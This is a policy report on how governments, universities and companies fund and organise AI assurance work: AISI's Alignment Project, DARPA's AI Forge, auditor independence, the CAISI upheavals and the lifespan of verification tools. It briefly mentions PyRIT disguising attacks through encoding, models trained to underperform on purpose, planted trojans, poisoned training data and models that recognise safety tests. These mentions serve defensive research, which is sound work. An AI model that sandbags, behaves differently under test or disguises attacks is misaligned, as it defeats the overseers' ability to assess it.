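AISI's Alignment Project pays outside researchers to work on keeping AI systems under control and in line with what people intend. AISI launched it in July 2025 with £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with OpenAI among the new contributors, and AISI had announced the first 60 grants. The grants cover many subjects, from interpretability to economics, so they don't all test a single hypothesis.

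Some of the theory in this area comes close to a guarantee. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue before a judge about a question too hard for a person to check directly. Suppose one system states the total of a million numbers, and the other says the total is wrong. The first must give a total for each half of the list. If the overall total is wrong, either the two halves don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong too. The second system picks the half it disputes, and they repeat the process. Because 2²⁰ is just over a million, only one number is left after 20 rounds, and the judge can check it against the list.

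Theorists have proved that a judge with limited time can settle far harder questions by hearing a debate between perfect debaters than by working alone. In practice, though, a trained model may not find the best argument, a human judge may get the last step wrong, and a question such as "is this plan safe?" may not divide neatly into parts that anyone can look up.

### AI Forge's fifteen challenges

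DARPA and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, launched AI Forge in June 2026 with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as CAISSI was then called. According to NSF, the hypothesis is that research done before companies start competing over products can help industry and federal agencies adopt AI innovations faster. Universities do the research, and AI companies are meant to provide access to large models and computing power.

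The research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge*, came partly out of a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. It contains 15 challenges in three groups. These are the ten on interpretability, or understanding why a model does what it does, and on robustness to attack:

| Interpretability | Robustness |
|---|---|
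| Find the internal causes of a model's behaviour well enough to predict it | Make models resilient to tampered training data |
| Trace failures that develop over many steps, without seeing inside the model | Defend against attackers, including AI, that learn and adapt |
| Automate explanations and check that they are true | Keep groups of agents working safely when an enemy controls some of them |
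| Follow an agent's goals, plans, memory and use of tools | Protect models that keep learning while in use |
| Judge AI-generated science that goes beyond human expertise | Create benchmarks good enough to support decisions about deployment |

The five on control cover models that ask for help at the right time, records of where each component came from, secure sandboxes, intervention while an agent is running, and evaluations that predict real performance.

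Most of these challenges call for better evidence rather than proof. Tampered training data is one exception, because DARPA wants methods that can "verifiably bound" how much suspect data can affect a model. One known method does this for small classifiers. Engineers split the training data into, say, 101 parts, train a separate model on each part and let the models vote. Suppose 70 vote "stop sign" and 31 vote "speed limit". Each tampered file is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Nineteen tampered files could reduce the majority to 51 against 50 but could not overturn it. Applying this method to language models would require developers to train 101 of them, each much less capable because it was trained on only 1 per cent of the usual data.

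Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers AI Forge, and a Governing Council chooses the projects. Universities submit short proposals, and the council invites the best teams to a "Pitch Day" before making its final selection. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, each university can submit one proposal per round, on one challenge, and only US universities and military academies can take part. This excludes national laboratories and federally funded research centres. An early announcement, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, mentioned awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the first round was limited to $1.5 million per project.

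That round had closed by late August 2026. By then, 129 institutions had joined, and GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, listed no active projects. DARPA still listed no awards in October. Projects will last 12 months and DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months, so it may revise them twice before a team finishes.

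## Do public laboratories have different incentives from universities and companies?

Military and intelligence agencies need AI that works when lives are at stake, connects safely to old computer systems and passes strict certification. In the research agenda for AI Forge, DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that companies underfund research on these needs because it has no immediate commercial payoff. DARPA gives no figures, and as a funder of research it has an interest in saying this, but economists have a standard explanation of why it might be true.

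Suppose a new way to test AI agents costs £10 million to develop and would save each of five companies £4 million. It is worth developing, because the companies would save £20 million between them. But a company that paid for it alone would lose £6 million, and its rivals could use the published method for free, so each company does best to wait for another to pay. Economists call such a method a public good, and governments often pay for public goods.

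Companies may also spend too little because other people bear much of the cost of an accident. If a failure would cost the developer £10 million and everyone else £100 million, a developer that counts only its own losses will not take enough care.

By the same arithmetic, if one of the five companies would save £12 million, it should develop the method for its own use, and it may lose little by releasing it afterwards. If the cost fell to £1 million, any of the five would gain by paying for it. The theory therefore predicts that companies will do some assurance work, but too little.

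### What companies give away

Companies publish a lot of their assurance work. Anthropic, for example, released Petri, a free auditing tool, in October 2025. In Petri, one AI model talks to the model being tested, playing the user and making up the results of any tools. Another model then scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception or flattery. Anthropic needs tests like these before it releases each model, whatever its rivals do. It built Petri on Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, so a public laboratory had already done some of the work.

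Microsoft's PyRIT, released in 2024, does a similar job for red teams. It disguises many attacks through translation or encoding, sends them to a model, and scores the replies.

Amazon uses formal verification to check the rules its cloud customers write about who can read which files. Its tool Zelkova turns the rules into logic and checks whether any request from a stranger could get through. By 2022 the company was running about a billion such checks a day, according to Amazon's Neha Rungta. Customers value these checks because a mistake in the rules could expose their data. Amazon has not released Zelkova publicly, but the tool relies on solvers from Microsoft, Stanford and the University of Iowa that anyone can use.

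Interpretability research is harder to explain as a by-product of selling products. Anthropic and Google DeepMind spent years publishing work on what happens inside models before it had an obvious use in a product, and both have released tools for other researchers. They may have done it for safety, to attract staff who want to publish, or both. Companies do some of the leading work on interpretability, which is one of AI Forge's three subjects.

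DARPA's argument is also weak for some of the individual challenges, because any company that sells AI agents needs secure sandboxes and a way to trace what went wrong. The argument is stronger for an agent that works across several levels of secrecy without leaking information between them, or for a group of agents that can keep working after an enemy has taken over some of them. Few commercial customers would pay for either. Frontier companies helped to choose the challenges, which suggests that they want the results, even if they would prefer someone else to fund the work.

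The economic argument is strongest where no single company would gain enough from the work to pay for it. NIST's comparison of face recognition programs is useful to buyers, but most vendors would gain little from paying for a ranking that places them below the leaders. The market for proofs about collision-avoidance networks is tiny, which helps explain why governments provided so much of the money for the proofs.

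AI is making the argument weaker for software, because a tool that costs as little to build as Vibecheck, the network verifier that researchers made with an AI agent, can be worth building for a single user. But AI has not much reduced the cost of studies that put beginners in a laboratory for weeks to find out whether a model helps them.

More company spending would not solve the problem of trust, either. Even if Anthropic released the best auditing tool available, outsiders would still want someone else to run it on Claude.

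### What each employer rewards

Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge, says that companies have the huge models and computing power, while universities do deep research and train new people. In DARPA's announcement, he calls research that needs both "difficult to pursue in either environment alone".

University researchers advance mainly by publishing something new. This encourages them to invent tools and find flaws in other people's. Stanford's Reluplex and the University of Utah's random tests of compilers both came out of this system. But researchers have little incentive to repeat a test or maintain a tool. Nobody would earn a doctorate for running another round of the face recognition tests that NIST has run for decades.

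The preference for novelty can also let weak results through. Leading conferences accepted the thirteen defences that Carlini and three colleagues broke in 2020. Breaking them was also novel, so the researchers who corrected the mistake were rewarded too. Academics can sometimes arrange to get credit for routine work. The annual verification contest has run seven times, and its organisers publish a paper on each edition.

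Companies reward work that helps a product. They have good reason to find faults before their customers do, and they have records of real use that no university can match. They have less reason to publish the faults they find. They sometimes do, as when OpenAI reported that its newer models increasingly recognise safety tests, but outsiders cannot tell how many other unfavourable findings a company has withheld.

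According to the Federation of American Scientists, many senior researchers in industry have limited opportunities to publish, and many leading ones have looked for university posts despite much lower pay.

Public laboratories reward work that serves a mission. Langley's mathematicians could spend years on the meaning of "well clear" because aviation needed a definition, and they did not have to sell it. A laboratory with no product to protect can also publish its failures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory published its poor results on a tiny collision-avoidance network, which a company trying to sell that network would have had little reason to do.

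A laboratory's mission can also exclude some problems from its work. NASA's tools are mostly for flight, and DARPA's programmes are mostly for defence. CAISI concentrates on threats to national security, so it has less to offer on how chatbots affect lonely teenagers. Ministers can change the mission too. When the British government renamed its AI institute in 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and not on freedom of speech.

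Governments can also prevent or discourage a laboratory from reporting what it finds. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Critics fear that the administration could change or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be true, and outsiders will find it hard to tell without published reports.

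### Testing by agreement

AISI and CAISI test unreleased models because the developers let them. AISI's access also depends on the American government. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US had reviewed them. It said this was "because they're American companies", as Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), adds that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

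The administration had changed its mind by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The request seems to have lasted only weeks, but pre-release testing has to fit into a short period, so even a brief interruption can mean that a model is released without it.

A law can make access to models more reliable. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses. Britain and the United States have depended on developers' cooperation.

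#### Borrowed expertise

DualChem, the set of chemistry questions that CAISSI released with Scale AI, shows how an institute can use a company's skills. The two worked under a cooperative research and development agreement, which they announced in February 2025. Under such an agreement, a US government laboratory can contribute staff and facilities but cannot pay its partner.

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the idea came from the company's early contacts with the centre. Scale knew how to build high-quality tests, while the government knew more about the risks and could bring people together. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. This division of labour was sensible because a company choosing the subject itself might have picked one in which its customers' models did well.

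Scale still has its own interests. It sells testing systems to governments and companies, and Fenkell said it could easily build more tests in any area the government cared about. It has also sold training data to AI developers, and Meta, which makes AI models, bought a 49 per cent stake in Scale in 2025. None of this shows that anything is wrong with DualChem. But because Scale keeps the questions private, CAISSI is the obvious body to check that no developer has seen them, and it needs enough experts of its own to do that.

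#### Credits from the companies under test

In October 2026, the British government announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in model credits, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). These credits let the laboratory use the companies' models without paying. Their face value could be twice the public money, but they probably cost the companies less than that because the companies run the models themselves.

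The laboratory's main job is to look for dangerous organisms, not to judge OpenAI and Anthropic, so the conflict of interest is smaller than one might expect from the sum. It could still grow if scientists build their methods around the two companies' models and find it expensive to switch when the credits run out. Ministers may also hesitate to impose costly rules on companies that supply so much of a national laboratory's computing.

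AISI, which does test these companies' models, is in a better position because the same package gives it an extra £120 million of public money. However, OpenAI also contributes to AISI's Alignment Project.

#### The same small pool of people

Testers and developers compete for staff, and developers can pay far more. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the pay cap for the great majority of federal employees. Senior researchers receive at least five times the cap. Some also own shares in AI companies, which makes it harder for the government to employ them.

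A tester who hopes to join a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. People also move from developers to public laboratories, and someone who has worked on a frontier model knows better than most where to look for its faults. A public laboratory that hired no one from industry would be more independent but probably less competent at testing.

#### Would access otherwise be worse?

Defenders of these arrangements reply, largely correctly, that the institutes would know much less without them. Without an agreement, AISI could test a closed model only after its release, as an ordinary customer. It could not retrain the model to check for hidden abilities, and the developer's filters might block its questions about weapons.

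AISI's record suggests that cooperation has not made it timid. It has published its successful attacks on companies' safeguards, and its directors openly doubted current safety methods in their letter to the Prime Minister.

Dependence is more likely to affect what an institute asks for. An institute that wants to keep a good relationship with companies may not press them for access to models they still use only internally, and its published results would look just as rigorous. A legal right of access would make it easier to ask, even if the institute rarely used that right.

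### Who should choose the auditor?

The US government is relying on private auditors. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. They have now agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By the same date they are to form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls, with minimum internal standards for those controls in place by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

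If a company chooses its own auditor, it can get a favourable answer without any dishonesty on the auditor's part. Suppose a model is on the borderline, and each of five honest auditors has an even chance of passing it. A neutral body that picks one auditor at random will get a pass half the time. A company that can try all five in turn and publish only a pass will get one

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97 per cent of the time,

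if the auditors judge independently. In practice, the company would probably learn which auditor was most lenient and go straight there. Auditors have a reason to be lenient too. Many are small organisations that can easily come to depend on the companies they assess, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out.

#### A clearinghouse for audits

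Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose to take the choice away from the companies in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The clearinghouse would be a federal body, and it would work like this:

1. It accredits private auditing firms that meet minimum standards, and oversees them.
2. Developers that opt in pay fees, which help to finance the auditors.
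3. When a model needs an audit, the clearinghouse assigns an auditor to it.

An auditor would no longer need to please a developer to get the next contract. The paper compares this with the way accredited firms audit public companies' accounts under an independent board.

Garcia and Siegel Singh argue against having a government agency do the audits itself. They say recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and that agencies will come under more partisan influence. This also counts against their own proposal, because a president who can pressure an agency could also pressure a federal clearinghouse. A dozen private auditors might be harder to influence at once, but the clearinghouse would decide which of them kept their accreditation.

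The opt-in fee is another weak point because a developer with something to hide can stay out, and one that dislikes its results can leave. Customers and insurers might push developers to take part. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) mentions both as possible sources of pressure in an article on AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote outside audits. If governments refused to buy models that had not been through the clearinghouse, the fee would in practice be mandatory.

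The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raises several objections to a similar idea, an AI version of FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees US stockbrokers. One is that before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the ratings proved unreliable. The clearinghouse partly meets this objection because, unlike a bond issuer, an AI developer could not take its business elsewhere.

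Its board could still drift towards the industry's view. FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members, but public members can acquire conflicts of interest too. A body with early access to every frontier model would also be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, a risk FINRA has never had to face. Spreading the work among several auditors would avoid creating a single enormous target, but each firm might be easier to break into than a government laboratory.

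Even fully independent auditors may look for the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most and protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a company might point to its certificate after an accident even though the audit never covered the fault that caused it.

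#### Licences, insurance and federal centres

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* favours a market instead. The government would set the safety outcomes it wanted and license several verification organisations, which would compete for business. A developer that volunteered for a check would gain a mark of trust and more certainty about its legal position. Competition could improve the tests, but it could also make them easier to pass, since the developer is the customer.

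LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to that conflict of interest and recommends compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a model's risks loses its own money. This should work well for common accidents, where insurers can learn from past claims, but it gives much less protection against a catastrophe. If a policy pays out at most £1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs £1 billion or £100 billion.

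Public laboratories could also do the assessments. Under an executive order of June 2026, the US government asks developers for access to some models for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. A classified test of cyber abilities determines which models qualify. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

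As a remedy, Mingyan Liu suggests in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money and are well placed to contradict them. They also already have secure buildings and experienced staff. An extra assessor would take time, and the agencies would still make the final decision. The centres do depend on the departments that sponsor them, so they are less well placed to contradict the Pentagon.

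Each of these plans needs a way to tell good auditors from bad ones, and public laboratories have already tried one. NIST tested trojan detectors on models with planted faults, and AISI tested human auditors on models trained to do badly on purpose. A clearinghouse could give every applicant a similar set of faulty and clean models and accredit only the applicants who could tell them apart. AISI's auditors could not reliably tell which models were doing badly on purpose, so the first round might accredit nobody to look for that fault.

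## Does the work survive changes of budget, programme and government?

An aircraft can stay in service for thirty years, and someone has to maintain the tools that support its safety case for that long. NASA has a good record of this. Copilot, its language for writing runtime monitors, began under a contract awarded in 2008, and new versions still appear 18 years later. Langley has relied on the proof checker PVS since the 1990s. By contrast, DARPA programmes usually end within about five years, and the oldest AI safety institutes date only from 2023.

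These examples probably make NASA's record look better than it is, because few people remember the tools it dropped. Looking at what happened to particular tools when their first funding ran out is more useful.

### After the programme ends

DARPA deliberately runs its programmes for a limited time. HACMS ran from 2012 to 2017 and Assured Autonomy from 2018 to 2023. The agency's programme managers usually stay for only three to five years, so they can't spend a whole career there defending one bad idea. The newer AI programmes are even shorter, with 36 months for AIQ, up to 24 for CLARA and 12 for each AI Forge project.

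A DARPA programme is long enough to build a tool but often too short to get it into service. Auto GCAS, the system that pulls fighter jets up before they hit the ground, took nearly 30 years to go from idea to adoption, about the length of six DARPA programmes in a row.

Work on the network verifier Marabou continued after Assured Autonomy ended, and version 2.0 appeared the following year. Its developers already worked at two universities and could publish papers about the tool, so they had the means and a reason to carry on. Marabou was absent from the 2026 verification contest, perhaps because fewer people now work on it, or only because they had other priorities.

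TrojAI, IARPA's search for sabotaged models, had a less satisfactory end. The programme only reached language models, the systems that matter most today, in 2024, and NIST and its partners made its last test models that same year.

Work on PVS and Copilot has been steadier because NASA's own engineers use them, and an engineer who needs a tool for next year's flight tests has a strong reason to find money for it. Galois, which helped start Copilot, was still working on it with NASA more than a decade later.

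### How Australia gave up the seL4 team

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, took over the team behind the seL4 kernel in 2015 through its Data61 division. In April 2020 the developers created an independent seL4 Foundation. June Andronick, who led the team, said in CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation* that the foundation would provide a "sustainable, long-term trajectory" for the kernel.

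About a year later, in May 2021, CSIRO disbanded the team. It was reorganising Data61 around a new strategy built on AI, and InnovationAus reported that the seL4 researchers would either move to AI projects or lose their jobs. A spokesperson quoted in iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* said the team's field was a "mature area" that was well supported outside CSIRO.

Larry Marshall, CSIRO's chief executive, gave a Senate committee another reason. According to InnovationAus, he said CSIRO did not believe the team could develop an Australian company around the technology. He also told the senators that seL4 was very good for the security of mobile phones and that the breakthrough came in the early 2000s. Gernot Heiser, the team's founder, quotes this evidence in *There's more to it, Dr Marshall* (2021), a post on his blog, microkerneldude. In fact, the team finished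 its proof in 2009, and one of seL4's best-known uses was in Boeing's helicopter.

A commercial test makes sense for many research projects but is a poor way to judge a free kernel like seL4. Anyone can use seL4, so most of the benefit goes to people outside Australia. A government that counts only the gains at home will spend too little on such work, for the same reason that a company does.

Less than two weeks after CSIRO confirmed its decision, the University of New South Wales (UNSW) gave the seL4 team six months of funding, according to iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*. UNSW also took on the team's outstanding contracts. By July the team, which calls itself Trustworthy Systems, had announced its return to the university. Andronick and some of her colleagues started a company, Proofcraft, which maintains and extends the proofs.

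Trustworthy Systems found new funding after the break-up. It reported in June 2022 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was supporting its research. The team also had a grant from the Australian Research Council, awarded before the break-up, which helped pay for a security proof of seL4 on RISC-V processors.

CSIRO was therefore partly right that others would support the work. But six months of emergency funding was weak support, and the rescue demanded a lot from the people who carried it out. In November 2021 Heiser wrote in microkerneldude's *Dishonest and Contradictory* (2021) that he had mostly been working 60-hour weeks to undo the damage to the team and to seL4, and that he was winning. Heiser was a party to the dispute, and had already called the team CSIRO's "shining example of research excellence" in microkerneldude's *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done* (2021). Still,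 CSIRO's own plan broke up the team, and a leading researcher who spends half a year on a rescue has less time for research.

Today a university does the research, a company maintains the proofs and a foundation coordinates the users. No single funder can now end the project by changing its strategy, although each of the three has to find its own money.

CSIRO also misjudged demand. It dropped formal methods to make room for AI, and five years later Britain's ARIA is paying for formally verified software to contain AI agents. Few people in 2021 could have predicted that AI would make proofs so easy to produce or containment so important. This uncertainty is a reason for a public laboratory to keep a small team in a field where it leads the world, even when its priorities change.

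If a government closed such a team now, AI agents could do much of the routine updating of the proofs as the code changed. They would be less helpful in persuading an aircraft maker to rely on the kernel.

### NASA's budget, requested and enacted

The US president sends Congress a budget request each year, but Congress decides what agencies get. For NASA, the two have recently been very far apart. The table gives the figures in millions of dollars:

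| | 2025 enacted | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeronautics | 935.0 | 588.7 | 935.0 | 609.5 |
| Space technology | 1,100.0 | 568.9 | 920.5 | 624.3 |
| Safety, security and mission services | 3,092.3 | 2,118.3 | 3,000.0 | 1,998.6 |
| NASA total | 24,838.3 | 18,809.1 | 24,438.3 | 18,829.1 |

The first two columns come from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* and the others from Dreier (2026), *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*. A US fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

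NASA's aeronautics budget funds much of the agency's work on drones, monitors and formal methods. The 2026 request would have cut it by 37 per cent, but Congress kept it at $935 million. The 2027 request would cut it by 35 per cent. Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, wrote in April 2026 that Congress had already shown broad resistance to the new request by rejecting a near-duplicate a few months before.

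A proposed budget cut can do harm even if Congress rejects it. On 30 September 2025, Bob Pearce, the head of NASA aeronautics, described his plans for a cut of about 40 per cent, according to Aerospace America (2025). Congress had not yet decided, although a House committee had approved $775 million and the Senate's version kept funding almost level. Pearce had already reorganised his priorities around the proposed cut, and he said that "lots of folks" had left.

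About a fifth of NASA's staff left in 2025, according to Dreier. Congress can restore a budget with one vote, but hiring and training people takes much longer. Small tools are especially vulnerable to staff losses. If each person independently had a 20 per cent chance of leaving, a tool with one maintainer had a 20 per cent chance of losing its only expert, while a tool with three had a 0.8 per cent chance (0.2³) of losing them all. The real risk for the tool with three was higher, because people in the same office often leave for the same reasons.

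The threat of cuts also discourages long projects. The 2026 request proposed $588.7 million for aeronautics in every year to 2030. If Congress had an 80 per cent chance of restoring the money each year, and each decision were independent, a five-year project would have only a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of avoiding a cut, so a sensible manager might choose a shorter one.

#### Independent software checks

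The 2026 request would have cut NASA's Agency Technical Authority budget line by 65 per cent, from $196.1 million in 2024 to $69.6 million. This line has traditionally paid for safety specialists who do not answer to the projects they review. They include staff at the Independent Verification and Validation programme in West Virginia, which checks critical software that other teams have written.

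Congress cut the wider safety, security and mission services account by only 3 per cent from the year before. That left enough money to keep the checkers, although the account's total does not protect any particular programme within it. The 2027 request for the account is even lower than the 2026 request.

Cutting independent checking is a tempting way to save money because missions can still launch without it. The effect of the cut may not appear until a spacecraft fails years later.

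A tool can also lose its main user when a mission ends. NASA's Lunar Gateway project chose the R2U2 monitor for the software that would manage its space station. The 2026 budget request would have ended Gateway's funding after 2027. Iowa State University could keep developing R2U2 but would lose the chance to show that the monitor works on a crewed spacecraft.

### The American centre changes its name twice

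The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. According to MeriTalk, the institute survived the change of president, but with a new name and mission. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, with less emphasis on safety.

It became CAISSI in autumn 2026, after President Trump's order on the term "super intelligence". This second change was mostly one of wording. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

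NIST says that CAISI's current mission includes both evaluating American AI systems and representing US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Defending American products in other countries may make CAISI reluctant to publish their faults.

The international network of institutes no longer has "safety" in its name either. NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

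#### Four days, then three months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026. The White House removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director, according to ABC News.

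The testing continued through all this. In May, the centre signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had been renegotiated and were still in force. The Commerce Department later removed the details of the new agreements from its website without explanation, but two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models.

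Public reporting was disrupted more. In June, officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out that month's executive order on testing AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Trump's opponents objected, and so did at least one Republican. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina argued that the centre's public work on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

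The halt in publishing was only partial, though. The centre's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and the centre later tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, with Britain's AISI. It also still publishes guidance. NIST lists the centre's draft on measuring uplift alongside new advice on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

The main loss is therefore public evidence about American models. In late 2024 the institute and AISI published joint reports on their pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers who want that kind of information now have to rely on the companies or on AISI.

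The centre's influence is also weak. Transformer found that it played only a small part in the government's decisions to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The developers' reports on Mythos, Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. The centre may have found some that the developers did not list, but outsiders cannot check.

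#### A bill to make it permanent

No law requires the centre to exist. On 18 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress to change that. The House Science Committee approved the bill a week later by 29 votes to 0.

The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, compared with the up to $10 million that Congress provided for 2026. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only sets what Congress may spend, so the centre would still need an appropriation every year.

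Transformer puts the centre's 2026 income at about $15 million, made up of the $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. With a third of its money coming from a loan, the centre will struggle to offer secure jobs.

The bill must pass the full House and the Senate. If it does not pass both before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

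A law would make the centre harder to abolish, and steadier work might attract better staff. The law would probably not have kept Burns in the job, since a president can still choose who runs an office, and it would not by itself bring back the missing reports. Congress could help more by requiring the centre to publish its findings within a fixed period, with an exception for details that would help an attacker.

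### Britain's institute has done better so far

AISI began under a Conservative government in 2023. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, and it has now worked under three prime ministers. In February 2025 Labour replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and narrowed its scope to the most serious risks, but AISI continued to test models, release software and publish results.

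AISI's funding has grown too. The government announced an extra £120 million in October 2026, which is more than twelve times the American centre's current annual appropriation. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as the American centre.

Part of the difference is political. Both main British parties have wanted AISI to succeed, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, so other parts of government would notice if it disappeared.

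But AISI's legal position is not much stronger than CAISI's, because it is a directorate of a ministry, and ministers can reorganise their departments without a new law. A prime minister who cared less about AI, or who wanted to please an American president, could shrink it quickly. NASA's tools have lasted through many presidents, while AISI's record covers only three years, all with good political support.

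### Universities and companies

A university can study a subject for centuries, but the people who write its software leave every few years. An American doctorate takes about five or six years, and a typical research grant lasts about three. When the student who wrote a program graduates, the next student often prefers to start something new.

Academic tools that last usually have a senior researcher who takes them from job to job. The network verifier α,β-CROWN, for example, has moved to a different university since 2021. Marabou became a joint project of Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem after Reluplex's lead author, Guy Katz, moved from Stanford to the Hebrew University. Such a tool is much more likely to survive the end of a grant than the loss of its senior researcher.

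Companies can pay a stable team well, but they can also change direction suddenly. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superhuman AI and promised it, over four years, a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months. No DARPA programme in this field has ended so soon after its launch.

Some changes of direction have better reasons. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that explaining completely how a model works has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already bases some monitors on such tools, although the team does not consider them reliable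 enough to be the main defence.

That is probably a sensible choice for a company whose models improve every few months. A monitor that works next year may prevent more harm than a complete theory in ten years. But Anthropic was one of the biggest supporters of the older goal, and other researchers had no say in the decision.

A company's tool can outlast the company's interest in it if other people can take it over. Leonardo de Moura started the proof checker Lean at Microsoft, then left for Amazon in 2023. That year he also helped found the Lean Focused Research Organization, a nonprofit that employs developers to maintain Lean and is funded largely by donations. Like seL4, Lean had outside users who needed it and a licence that let them continue developing it.

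Public funders could support the long-term interpretability research that Anthropic is leaving. One of AI Forge's challenges is to find the internal causes of a model's behaviour. But AI Forge's projects last only 12 months, so their researchers have even less time than Anthropic's.

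## How open are the tools and data, and who uses them?

Lean and seL4 outlived their first sponsors' interest because outsiders needed the code and had a licence to take it over. The table compares the licences and users of ten tools. Public money funded at least part of nine of them, and the tenth, Petri, came from a company.

| Tool | Who paid | Who maintains it | Licence | Recent version | Best evidence of use |
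|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | NASA | NASA | BSD | 4.8 (July 2026) | NASA's drone test flights |
| PVS | SRI, NASA, DARPA and others | SRI | BSD | 8.1 | NASA's proofs about DAIDALUS |
| DAIDALUS | NASA | NASA | NASA's own | 2.0.3a (September 2023) | UPS delivery drones, US Navy |
| seL4 | Australian governments, DARPA and others | seL4 Foundation, Proofcraft | GPL | 13.0 (July 2024) or later | Boeing's pilotless helicopter |
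| Marabou | DARPA, the FAA, companies and others | Stanford, Hebrew University | BSD | 2.0 (2024) | Research on robots and job scheduling |
| NNV | DARPA and others | Vanderbilt University | Public code that needs MATLAB | 3 (September 2026) | Fifth place in the 2026 verifier contest |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | IBM, DARPA | IBM and volunteers, under a foundation | MIT | 1.20.1 (July 2025) | Microsoft built a security tool on it |
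| Dioptra | NIST | NIST | CC BY | 1.1.0 | NIST names no outside users |
| Inspect | British government | AISI, Meridian Labs | MIT | 0.3.285 or later (November 2026) | Two independent testers gave up their own tools for it |
| Petri | Anthropic | Meridian Labs | Open source | 3.0 (May 2026) | Anthropic's tests of its own models, AISI |

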